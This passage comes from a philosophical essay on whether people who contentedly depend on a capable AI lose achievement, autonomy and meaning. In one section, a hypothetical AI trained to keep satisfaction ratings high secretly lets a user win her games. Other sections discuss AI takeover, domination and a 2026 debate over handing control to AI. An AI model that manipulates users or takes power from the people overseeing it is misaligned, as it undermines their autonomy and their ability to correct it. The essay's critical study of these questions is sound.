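Fletcher (2007) objects to the evolutionary version of the reply in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, pointing out that evolution also explains why people feel and value pleasure. Early humans who enjoyed eating, mating and learning about their surroundings would have done these things more and left more descendants. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of achievement, it should cast the same doubt on the value of pleasure. Crisp concedes that his evolutionary account is not enough to debunk achievement, but Fletcher thinks Crisp still has to explain why it should count against achievement and not against pleasure.

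A hedonist might answer that we know the value of pleasure and pain more directly than the value of achievement. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that severe pain gives the person who feels it evidence that it is bad. A toothache seems bad even to someone with no theory about toothaches, whereas people can reasonably wonder whether breaking a sprint record has any point. But *Against meta-ethical hedonism* questions whether these convictions, however strong, have a specially secure source. Katz (2008) thinks that science could undermine them, by showing that our judgments about pleasure are only an adaptation that helped people cooperate, or confirm them, by showing that they respond to something real. Rachels's argument gives hedonists some advantage, especially about pain, but it supports only the claim that pleasure is good, and the welfarist case needs pleasure to be the only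 good.

Silverstein goes further and claims that since all our desires lead back to happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us. This is surprising, because he has just argued that desires are unreliable evidence of what is good. The origin of a desire also does not tell us whether its object is worth having. Many children learn to read to please their parents, but that is not the only reason reading is worthwhile. Mill described people who first want money for what it buys and end up wanting it for itself, and they seem to have made a mistake. To know whether achievement is more like reading or money, we would need to know whether it is good in itself, which is the question in dispute.

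Silverstein's explanation also creates a problem for defenders of contented dependence. If people learned to want achievement because it made them happy, losing it will probably make them less happy unless something replaces it. The better the explanation, the more reason there is to doubt that people without achievements would have as much pleasure.

Some other hedonist replies do not depend on where desires come from. Crisp thinks the standard for achievement is arbitrary, since a great novel would look ordinary if everyone could write like Tolstoy. He also notes that achievement seems to require free will, whereas pleasure is good whether or not anyone is free. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, adds that what matters may be how well the history of the world goes, not who does what. Most patients would rather have a cure from a machine than wait for a human to discover one, but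 this shows only that the cure matters more than the credit. The post concedes that none of its arguments is conclusive.

### Doing things the hard way

People can also enjoy achieving things that nobody needs. Bradford mentions those who bake their own bread or brew their own beer when they could easily buy better. Suppose Omar takes up baking. An AI could easily send him a better loaf, but he likes learning how dough behaves, and his pleasure does not depend on anyone needing his bread. Bradford uses such hobbies as evidence that people value difficulty for its own sake, but a hedonist can say that they show how much people enjoy it.

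Lee Sedol's career challenges this reply, because nobody needed him to play Go. He had won 18 world titles when he announced his retirement in November 2019. He told reporters that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm call this despair. Much of his satisfaction apparently came from being the best, and a machine took that away without changing the game.

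Unlike Lee, most people have always known that someone else plays better. But the same problem could affect anyone who enjoys being the first to find something out. Alpöge was guided by an open problem, and mathematicians can't make it open again by agreeing to ignore the proof.

Machine superiority may also make the achievement itself smaller, depending on how we measure difficulty. If difficulty is relative to the person, as in Jim's case, a human victory at Go is worth as much as it was before AlphaGo. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) measures difficulty by how much effort competitors would need. If machines count as competitors, human victories at Go lost a great deal of their value in 2016. But machines probably should not count, since people still admire sprinters even though cars have been faster for a century.

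### Games as a substitute

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defends the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, which played all summer while the ant worked. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Players must also accept the rules because doing so makes the game possible, so a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game.

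Suits imagined a utopia where people can order a house telepathically, but one character builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill. Suits concluded that game-playing would be everyone's main activity there, and that it is the supreme good. In contented dependence, AI also meets people's needs without their effort, so games would be an obvious way for them to keep achieving things.

Hurka gives two reasons why playing a good game is valuable, though he does not think games are the supreme good. First, a good game is difficult, often in the way that is valuable on his model, because the player has to coordinate many steps and skills. Second, someone who plays for the sake of the difficulty loves a good thing for the feature that makes it good, which Hurka counts as a further good. Rock, paper, scissors isn't challenging enough to have much of this value. But a demanding game would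 give Ruth a real achievement as well as the pleasure of one, so an objective-list theorist would have to count it as a benefit to her.

Danaher and Nyholm mention the condition that people earn no extra credit for making a task arbitrarily harder. Omar would not become a better baker by tying one hand behind his back. This condition does not exclude games like golf, whose rules are not arbitrary in this way because golf would not exist without them. Danaher and Nyholm themselves think Lee's victories deserve praise, even though winning at Go is neither good nor bad in itself.

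Other philosophers think games appeal mainly for reasons other than difficulty. Tasioulas argues in reply to Hurka that the primary good in games is play. C. Thi Nguyen emphasizes the aesthetic experiences that games offer, although Hurka (2021) doubts that these account for as much of games' value as Nguyen claims. *Games and the Good Life* objects to both Hurka's view and Tasioulas's. The disagreement matters if contented people who depend on AI prefer easy games, because these can offer play and beauty but not much achievement.

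People go on playing games after machines overtake them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in December 2022 Chess.com announced that it had passed 100 million members. Many of those accounts are probably idle, and plenty of members will never study the game seriously, but chess plainly survived. Go has also kept its professional tournaments since Lee's defeat. *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (Hurka 2019) reports that people spent over $109 billion on video games in 2017, though that figure covers games of every kind, including very easy ones.

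Hurka accepts that even a difficult game may be a lesser achievement because nothing depends on it. He cites Parfit's example of a person who spends his life working to preserve Venice, and whose life goes better if Venice survives because of him. For the same reason, Hurka thinks we should admire Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. People in Suits's utopia could play at farming or medicine by following the same procedures as farmers and doctors today, but they would not be feeding or curing anyone.

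Hurka still thinks such a utopia could be better on balance than any world where people's work is needed. He compares this view to G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, since there would be no such pain. Few people would preserve a disease so that surgeons could keep curing it.

The size of this loss also depends on the baseline. Compared with life today, Ruth's world lacks the achievement of saving a life by surgery. But a world with the same AI, in which people had kept their skills, would lack most of it too. If machines operated better than people, they would do the operations there as well, and human surgeons would mainly practice in case the machines failed. So most of this loss comes from AI's competence, and keeping up human skills would restore only a little of the achievement.

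### Whether people would keep playing

Suits assumed that people with nothing they needed to do would choose difficult games. Today's chess players are limited evidence for this, because they grew up in societies that still reward effort and expect children to practice things. AI can also play in people's place. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who had Claude improve a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible with the help of software. The friend had never run the game before, and he had a world record after a couple of days of prompting.

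Despain Zhou also expects his artistic skills to remain minimal, partly because of AI, but he is proud of the writing voice he worked to develop. One writer's experience doesn't prove much, though people might well keep up the skills they already care about and be slower to start new ones. If so, Omar's generation would keep playing chess, and the decline would begin with people like Ruth, who grew up with an AI that could do everything for them.

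People who can't run a power grid can still be superb at Go. To stay that way, they would need teachers, strong opponents and the habit of practicing from an early age. Ruth already spends part of most days on games an AI creates for her. If these get harder as she improves, and she sometimes loses, she may achieve as much as a serious chess player. But if the AI's makers trained it to keep her satisfaction ratings high, it might give her games she nearly always wins.

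## The objection from autonomy

If Ruth's AI secretly lets her win her games, she achieves less than she thinks. Many people would also say that the AI should not have made that decision for her. The objection from autonomy is that people who contentedly depend on AI no longer run their own lives, and that this is a loss even if they enjoy themselves and play difficult games well. "Autonomy" can mean making one's own choices, living by one's own values, or not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, and people can lose one of these while keeping the others.

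### Choices, values and power

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit for life, who has enough food and can decide when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear, but can't decide anything important. Ruth has much more choice, since she can decide whom to befriend and perhaps whether to have children. She can't become a surgeon, but most careers are out of reach for most people today too. An AI that loses games on purpose to keep her happy is a more serious threat to her autonomy, because it is manipulating her.

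Raz thought that people in modern industrial societies need autonomy to do well, because those societies expect them to choose their own jobs, homes and spouses. He accepted that people in other kinds of society can flourish without it. A defender of contented dependence could reply that Ruth lives in such a society, since nothing in her world requires her to choose a career.

L. W. Sumner is more concerned with where people's standards come from. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that welfare is authentic happiness, the happiness of someone who is informed and autonomous. One of his examples is a woman who relies for years on a partner who is deceiving her. When she finds out, she may still say that she was happy, but she will probably take back her judgment that her life was going well. For people to count as autonomous, Sumner requires only that their upbringing left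 them able to criticize the values it instilled.

In *Republicanism* (1997), quoted in Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to consider other people's interests as those people see them. On this view, a slave with a kind owner is unfree even if the owner never gives an order.

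The three kinds of autonomy come apart in these cases. Felix is an invented slave in ancient Rome.

| Person | Makes important choices | Has values of their own | Free of unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz's man in the pit | no | yes | yes |
| Felix, brought up to be loyal, whose kind owner lets him live as he likes | yes | no | no |
| Felix's brother, who has the same owner but hates slavery | yes | yes | no |
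| Ruth | yes, within limits | doubtful | no |

### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would be our master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might be kept as pets. Researchers who worry about this have mostly tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI care about human interests. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because people would still be pets even if the AI treated them kindly.

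1. A superintelligent AI would have the capacity to interfere in people's choices.
2. Nobody could force it to respect people's interests as they see them.
3. Anyone who has power of this kind over people dominates them, even without using it.
4. People who live under domination are not free.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, which is a strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

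Sparrow takes the first two steps of his argument from the researchers he criticizes. They care so much about friendliness because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to limit it, so its goodwill would be people's only protection.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Pettit. Governments routinely interfere in people's lives, but Pettit thinks citizens can still be free if they can effectively contest what their government does. Sparrow adds that their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it, but they could not stop it if it decided to do something else.

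Sparrow admits that an AI certain never to want to harm anyone pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He answers that people are still at its mercy if it could harm them should it want to. They would be free only if the AI were unable to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. He adds that fixing an AI's motives would be risky, because its idea of people's interests might diverge from their own.

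It is hard to believe that so much depends on whether an AI "never would" harm people or "never could". A parent could easily hurt a sleeping baby, and on most nights only love prevents it, yet few people think this makes the baby's life worse. A republican can reply that courts have some power over parents and that babies grow up. People who contentedly depend on AI would never outgrow that dependence, and no court could overrule the AI.

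Step 5 also needs more support than the first four steps give it. Unfreedom could be a serious loss and still be worth accepting in return for the end of most diseases. Sparrow mentions further harms, such as living in fear, pandering to the machine and finding it hard to make plans. These are harms to welfare, and most of them disappear if the care is reliable and people are satisfied. That leaves the claim that living at another's mercy is bad even for people who don't mind it.

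### Which powers people would lose

AI can gain a great deal of power without humans losing every kind of power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players, but he does not dominate them if they consent to it and he uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food and shelter and form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over how civilization develops.

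People in contented dependence have probably lost that influence, and the AI could control them. It is less obvious whether they are also incapacitated. Ruth has food, a home and close friends, but she could not keep herself alive without AI. If that makes her incapacitated, then so is nearly everyone in a modern city.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to be extremely powerful, and he regards the case for expecting this as speculative. But he is discussing AI systems that seize power and don't care about human flourishing. In contented dependence, people may give up the same powers without resisting, so the AI would not have to be strong enough to defeat them.

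He also suggests that AI systems might influence civilization by shaping people's beliefs and preferences, which may describe Ruth better than any of his three categories. People in Ruth's generation could vote on everything and get whatever they voted for, but the AI that brought them up would have decided most of the results in advance.

He also suggests that some AI systems might respect human flourishing and set up institutions to limit what any of them could do to people. This bears on Sparrow's second step, because such institutions would make abuse less likely. But on Pettit's account, citizens must be able to contest power themselves, so people who depended on one group of machines to protect them from another would be safer but no freer in his sense.

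### What a welfarist can reply

One reply is that autonomy matters mainly because people usually know their own interests best. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. If an AI knew even more, this reason for letting people decide would no longer apply. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, supporters of giving AI more authority reason similarly about cars. They say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it is logical for people to drive much less or not at all.

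The strength of this reply depends on the stakes. Suppose Ruth makes the right choice 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, and the right choice is worth 10 units of welfare to her. Letting the AI choose gains her 2.5 units on average, so she should choose for herself only if doing so is worth more than that. If the right choice is worth 1,000 units, as it might be in a medical emergency, letting the AI choose gains her 250 on average. So people could sensibly let an AI choose their cancer treatment and still insist on choosing their own friends.

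But these numbers rest on the assumption that choosing for oneself is worth something. Strict hedonists would count only the enjoyment people get from it, and whether people need to feel autonomous to be happy is an empirical question. Mill, however, wrote that people develop judgment and moral feeling only by making choices, and that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode". An AI that always chose better than Ruth might therefore make every decision go well but leave her less able to live her own life.

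A second reply is that domination may be wrong without making anyone worse off. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines breaking into someone's home while they are out, napping in their bed on his own clean sheets, and leaving no trace. He has wronged them, though it is hard to say how their life has become worse. If an AI's power over Ruth is like that, Sparrow can be right that she is unfree even if a hedonist is right that her welfare is as high as ever. Sparrow's conclusion counts against the welfarist case only if freedom is part of welfare or premise 1, that only welfare makes outcomes better or worse, is false.

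Pettit does connect domination to welfare, saying that people who escape it have less to be anxious about, need not keep guessing what the powerful want, and can look others in the eye. For people contentedly dependent on AI, reliable care might provide the first two benefits. It could also provide some of the third. If no human being had power over another, people could look each other in the eye more easily than many employees and wives can now, although the AI would have power over them all.

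Welfarists can also point out that most people already depend on markets, courts and power companies that they do not control. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania (2026) tells people who hope for something better to "stop demanding the impossible". Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If AI took over the government, that voter would personally lose very little control.

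The calculation is correct for each voter but leaves out what voters can do together. They can remove a president, but people in contented dependence could not remove the AI. A few million tiny losses of influence add up to the loss of self-government, which need not lower anyone's welfare by much. Anyone who thinks this is a terrible loss probably believes self-government matters apart from its effect on each person's life.

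### The happy slave

Suppose that Felix, a slave in Rome, is as happy as any free man there, that his owner will never sell or mistreat him, and that he would turn down his freedom. Hedonists have to say that his life is going well, and so do preference theorists who count only his actual wants. Most people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

Hedonists can answer that people may not really be imagining a happy slave. Slaveholders claimed for centuries that their slaves were content, and there is good reason not to believe them. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that whenever his conditions improved, he wanted freedom more. Hedonists can also condemn slavery for the enormous suffering it causes, even if it does not harm Felix.

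But Douglass went on to say that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", which is close to Sumner's point. If Felix's upbringing destroyed his ability to question slavery, then his satisfaction is weak evidence of how well his life is going. Sumner can say this without relying on an objective list, which is an advantage.

In return, Sumner has to give up the claim that how a life feels, or how satisfied a person is with it, settles how well it goes. If Felix had exactly the same feelings after years of careful reflection, they would count. The theory also doesn't establish how badly off Felix is. On this theory we can't take his word for it, so we would have to work out what he would think if he could question his upbringing, and that brings back the problems with the ideal adviser.

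Dogs and small children create another difficulty, because Sumner thinks their happiness counts toward their welfare even though they aren't autonomous. If Felix's upbringing left him with no ability to reflect, it seems strange to trust his happiness less than a dog's. Sumner could reply that Felix, unlike the dog, might have been autonomous. That is plausible, but it makes Felix's welfare depend partly on capacities he could have developed, which brings Sumner closer to perfectionism than he wanted to be.

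Sumner's theory also gives no grounds for objecting to slavery as such. If Felix read the philosophers, lived as a free man for a year, thought it over and went back, he would pass Sumner's test. Pettit would still call him unfree. Similarly, an AI could bring Ruth up to question everything, including her dependence on it. If she could make a good case for living without AI and was still happy as she was, Sumner would have to accept that she was doing well even though she could never leave.

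### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

These questions became a public argument after the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and Alexander says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes this. Handoverists put human interests first but think that AI systems that share those interests might serve them best by being in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and describes five versions, from "Kemalist AI" to "God". In the last, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. The argument is mostly about welfare, since it treats control as a means of serving people's interests.

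On November 11, Teslo replied that even these optimistic futures leave little room for self-determination. She doubted anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and found it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. Her concern about democracy would remain even if the AI proved trustworthy. She also worried that people would no longer be useful to one another, which could affect how well their lives go, whoever governs.

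Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry accept a handover to AI without wanting one. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said this "silent consensus" rests on a shared intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). He published the lecture on November 18 as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), in his own name and not OpenAI's. If he is right, many of these people are predicting a handover, and their prediction is not evidence about how it would affect welfare or self-government.

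On November 25, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had said that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. Castro quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report. On December 5, Williams argued that one could still reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

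Amodei bases his denial on self-government. He compared handing power to AI with accepting an efficient autocracy, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sensible, but keeping to it would not prevent contented dependence. People could delegate farming, medicine and engineering one task at a time, keep their parliaments, and still become unable to manage without AI.

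OpenAI's leaders took a firmer line. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On November 30, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* as saying they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Their reasoning is partly about safety, but they apply it even to perfectly aligned AI, which might be beyond human control simply because people could not understand it. A welfarist would ask how many cures and how much comfort they would give up for that control.

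The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but he doubts that its other opponents have a plan. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz 2026), he wrote that saying handover is not the plan "is not a plan". In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz 2026), he argued that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knew of was worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, nobody can have the same AI and the same abundance while keeping human control, so that outcome cannot serve as the baseline for comparison. People who want to govern themselves would then have to do without whatever only a superintelligence could give them.

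## Whether a happy life can lack meaning

People who gave up a superintelligence's cures to govern themselves might say their lives had more meaning, even if they were less happy. Several philosophers think this could be a sensible trade, because they regard meaning as a value separate from happiness. If these philosophers are right, Ruth could enjoy her life, get everything she wants, and still lack something valuable.

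### Theories of meaning

In *Happiness and Meaning* (1997), the philosopher Susan Wolf describes a meaningful life as one of active engagement in projects of worth. People have to care about their projects, so a surgeon who finds surgery tedious gets little meaning from it. The projects must also be worthwhile by some standard other than people's own enthusiasm. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Wolf doubts that smoking pot all day or doing endless crossword puzzles could make a life meaningful, however much a person loved it.

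One of Wolf's examples of a meaningless life is that of a person she calls the Blob, who spends night after night drinking beer and watching television comedies. The Blob may be perfectly content, and Ruth's neighbor Paul, whose days are flat and comfortable, sounds much the same. Ruth's life has more meaning by Wolf's standard, because Wolf counts relationships as projects and Ruth has close friends. But her games and stories might add little meaning, even if the games are difficult.

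Thaddeus Metz drops the requirement that people care about what they are doing, though he thinks caring can add meaning. In *Meaning in Life* (2013), he argues that people's lives are more meaningful the more they direct their reason toward fundamental conditions of human existence, which are those that explain or underlie many others. His examples include Nelson Mandela, Albert Einstein and Fyodor Dostoevsky. On this theory, Ruth could still get some meaning from caring for her friends or trying to understand physics. But she would presumably get much less than Einstein did, since she would be learning what the AI already knew.

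Subjectivists think that a life has meaning if the person living it finds it fulfilling. Richard Taylor's example in *Good and Evil* (1970) is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. Taylor supposes that the gods take pity on him and give him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. His task is as pointless as before, but Taylor thinks his life now has all the meaning anyone's life can have. Taylor also imagines Sisyphus using the stones to build a beautiful temple. Once he finishes it, he can only admire it, and Taylor expects him to be bored forever.

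Contented dependence passes Taylor's test if people find their days fulfilling, and an AI could ensure this by giving them the right desires. Wolf would say that the gods have only made Sisyphus enjoy a worthless activity. Paul fails even Taylor's test because nothing he does fulfills him, although he has no complaints.

### Being needed

Much of the meaning in people's lives comes from doing things that somebody needs. Wolf mentions a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces the same breakthrough a few weeks before he would have reached it. AI could put every researcher in that position. Jiao (2026), in *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, describes an archaeologist who had deciphered embalming recipes from the inscriptions on excavated jars and dreamed of a museum displaying her notebook in a hundred years. Jiao's first thought was that the profession might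 not exist by then. The archaeologist could go on deciphering jars for pleasure, but people could learn anything she had to teach faster from a machine.

Other sources of meaning don't depend on being useful in this way.

| Source of meaning | Does it require being needed? | In contented dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary work | yes | AI does it |
| Discovery | yes, if the point is to add to what people know | AI usually gets there first |
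| Rescue | yes | AI does it more reliably |
| Love and friendship | partly, by particular people | can survive, unless people come to prefer AI companions |
| Ritual | no, but people have to take part themselves | can survive |
| Appreciating art and nature | no | can survive, with more time for it |

Friendship is in the middle because people can need someone in different ways. A patient who needs an operation will gladly accept a better surgeon, but a grieving man who wants to talk to his oldest friend does not want a more skillful comforter instead. The need for a particular person could outlast any improvement in AI, though it might weaken if people grew up with machines that were always patient, amusing and available. Teslo thinks even relationships look uncertain in the futures AI developers describe.

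### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) gives the most detailed account of how people might live in what he calls a solved world, where technology is about as good as it can get. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs a job, but people still have practical reasons to do things in their free time. In deep redundancy, most of those reasons disappear too. People don't need to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into their brains. Contented dependence could involve only shallow redundancy. Ruth doesn't need to work, but she still has to practice if she wants to be good at a game.

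Bostrom thinks that a deeply redundant humanity could still have pleasure and rich experiences, such as close attention to something beautiful. People could do things for their own sake, and they could adopt artificial purposes, as they do in games. They would also have reasons that came from their ties to other people and to traditions, which he calls sociocultural entanglement. If a friend asks Ruth to sing at his wedding, a recording of a better singer won't fulfill his request. A family whose custom is to tend its ancestors' graves can't keep the custom by sending a robot.

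Reasons like these are the best answer to the complaint that every purpose in such a world would be made up. Ruth's friend wants her to sing, and nobody invented the wish to keep her busy. But usually little depends on whether such wishes are granted, and Bostrom's account of meaning is more demanding. He requires a purpose that takes up a large part of a person's life, that the person has strong reason to embrace, and that is justified by something beyond their everyday existence. Singing at weddings doesn't meet these conditions, but a religious vocation might, and AI wouldn't obviously take that away.

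John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for many people and getting worse, so we should welcome machines that can do it. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, agrees that work is meaningful only for a minority. He says many people enjoy the company at work more than the tasks, and that an improved version of village life could provide that company. His account is plausible for many jobs, but it doesn't explain why most Americans in the Blue Rose poll opposed a world without work.

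Danaher worries more about what happens outside work. If machines also do the science, run the charities and solve the moral problems, little connection remains between what people do and how the world goes. On Wolf's and Metz's theories, that connection is a large part of what makes a life meaningful. Danaher's preferred response is a "virtual utopia", in which people live largely through games and worlds of their own making and can still develop skills, virtues and friendships. Taylor could fully accept this. Metz would probably find less meaning in it than in Mandela's life, even if the players were as absorbed as he was.

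### A good outcome that disappoints

The journalist Kelsey Piper raised a similar worry in November 2026 in *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, an essay about what life might be like if AI goes well. In the future she describes, economic output grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet there is "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thinks AI that powerful ought to let people build a world they are eager to live in, rather than one they are "unhappily resigned to". The essay annoyed Hanania, and he was replying to it when he advised people to stop demanding the impossible.

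Resignation is unpleasant, so a hedonist can agree with Piper that resigned people would be missing something. But Ruth grew up with AI and isn't resigned to anything. Piper can still say that Ruth's world falls short of the best attainable future, unless Hanania is right that nothing better was possible.

Chapman would deny that people need something to look forward to. He thinks hope makes people undervalue their actual lives, and that meaning exists only in the present. He suggests it might be good on balance if AI left nothing to hope for. He also expects new meanings to replace the ones that fade, as they always have. That is a reasonable guess about felt meaning, but it is less convincing for projects of worth, because people can learn to care about something new more easily than they can make it worth caring about.

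### Happiness and meaning in surveys

*Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) reports an online survey of 397 American adults, conducted three times over a month. Respondents rated how happy and how meaningful their lives were on seven-point scales, using their own understanding of both words. The ratings were closely related, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.70 in two of the surveys. Squaring those figures shows that each rating accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variation in the other.

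The researchers then used partial correlations to look for differences. These show how something relates to happiness among people who report the same amount of meaning, and how it relates to meaning among people who are equally happy. In the table, an asterisk marks a correlation that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Answer | Happiness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Life is easy | 0.35* | 0.00 |
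| Able to buy what I want | 0.38* | −0.11 |
| Under stress | −0.47* | 0.18* |
| I am a giver | −0.17* | 0.32* |
| I try to help people in need | −0.06 | 0.23* |
| Connected to other people | 0.37* | 0.27* |
| Often bored | −0.20* | −0.22* |

Contented dependence would make life easy, satisfy people's wants and remove much of their stress. In this survey, people whose lives were like that were happier but found little or no more meaning in them. Dependence would also leave fewer people in need of help. Baumeister and colleagues describe a happy but relatively meaningless life as carefree, with easily satisfied desires and no difficult entanglements, which is close to the usual picture of enfeebled humanity. Friendship was linked to both happiness and meaning, so Ruth would probably report more meaning than that description suggests.

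These results are weaker than they look. The partial correlations leave out everything happiness shares with meaning, but people's actual happiness includes that shared part. Before that adjustment, people who helped others were also slightly happier (a correlation of 0.11). Being a giver accounts for only about 10% of the variation in meaning among equally happy people, and a correlation can't show that giving makes their lives more meaningful. The researchers tested so many items that some were bound to be significant by chance. They call the results tentative, and they left out a few that made little sense to them.

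The evidence about television is also mixed. In this survey, people who said that watching television reflected who they were reported more meaning and less happiness. *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality* describes a study by Choi and colleagues that asked people how they felt during their daily activities. People reported more happiness and less meaning while watching television, and the reverse during work and hospital visits. The two studies asked different questions, and a person can identify with television without finding any particular evening of it meaningful.

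Piper and Chapman could each find some support in the survey. People who often imagined the future reported more meaning (0.18) but slightly less happiness (−0.11). If people stopped looking ahead, they might be a little happier and find their lives a little less meaningful.

Oishi and Diener (2014) compared countries in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, using Gallup data on more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. Gallup asked, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" People in rich countries rated their lives much more highly overall, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. Sierra Leone, Togo, Laos and Senegal were near the top for meaning, according to The Dish's *Rich In Meaning* (2014).

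Within a country, the pattern is the opposite. Oishi explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* that Americans who are more satisfied with life also tend to find it more meaningful. Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven (2023) found the same split between and within countries in *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of 171 findings from 75 studies. Both patterns can hold if something about rich countries lowers everyone's sense of meaning, whether or not they are satisfied. Since AI would change whole societies, the comparison between countries is more relevant here.

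Oishi and Diener attribute part of the difference to religion, which is more important in poorer countries. If they are right, AI could make people rich without reducing their sense of meaning, as long as they kept their faith. A single yes-or-no question is a crude measure, but a newer survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries had a similar result. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how worthwhile their activities were and how well they understood their purpose in life. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, middle-income countries scored higher than rich ones on meaning and purpose.

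It is less clear that richer countries are happier. Oishi and Diener measured life satisfaction with Cantril's ladder, which asks people to place their lives on a scale from the worst possible to the best possible. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* compared 22 countries and found that income per person had a correlation of 0.58 with ladder scores, but only 0.05 with answers to a direct question about life satisfaction, and −0.08 with happiness. With so few countries, all three figures are imprecise, but they suggest that rich countries may score higher on the ladder because people think about money when they answer it. Oishi and Diener's data are therefore poor evidence that happier countries have less meaning, though they are decent evidence that wealth doesn't bring it.

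All these surveys measure whether people feel that their lives have meaning, which is what a subjectivist cares about. Baumeister and colleagues mention a terrorist as someone whose life might be very meaningful but unhappy. Wolf would say the terrorist is wrong to think his life is meaningful, because his project is worthless, and no questionnaire could settle that dispute. So even if everyone in Ruth's generation reported a strong sense of purpose, Wolf and Metz could still think those people's lives lacked meaning.

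### What a welfarist can say about meaning

A welfarist can add meaning to an objective list of what is good for people. Wolf treated meaning as part of a person's own good in her 1997 paper. Ruth may then be worse off than the surgeon without ever noticing. Ruth was 60 units ahead on pleasure and pain alone, so the surgeon would be better off overall if the extra meaning in the surgeon's life were worth more than 60 units. This view keeps premise 1 of the welfarist case, that only welfare makes outcomes better or worse, but rejects premise 2, which limits welfare to pleasure or satisfied wants.

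A hedonist can keep both premises by saying that meaning is good for people only because they enjoy feeling that their lives have meaning. Sameer and colleagues conclude that people have no innate need for meaning, though a sense of it can make them more satisfied, for instance by getting them more involved in life. If Ruth's days would be more enjoyable with a stronger sense of purpose, her yearly figures already reflect the lack of it, so counting it again would be a mistake.

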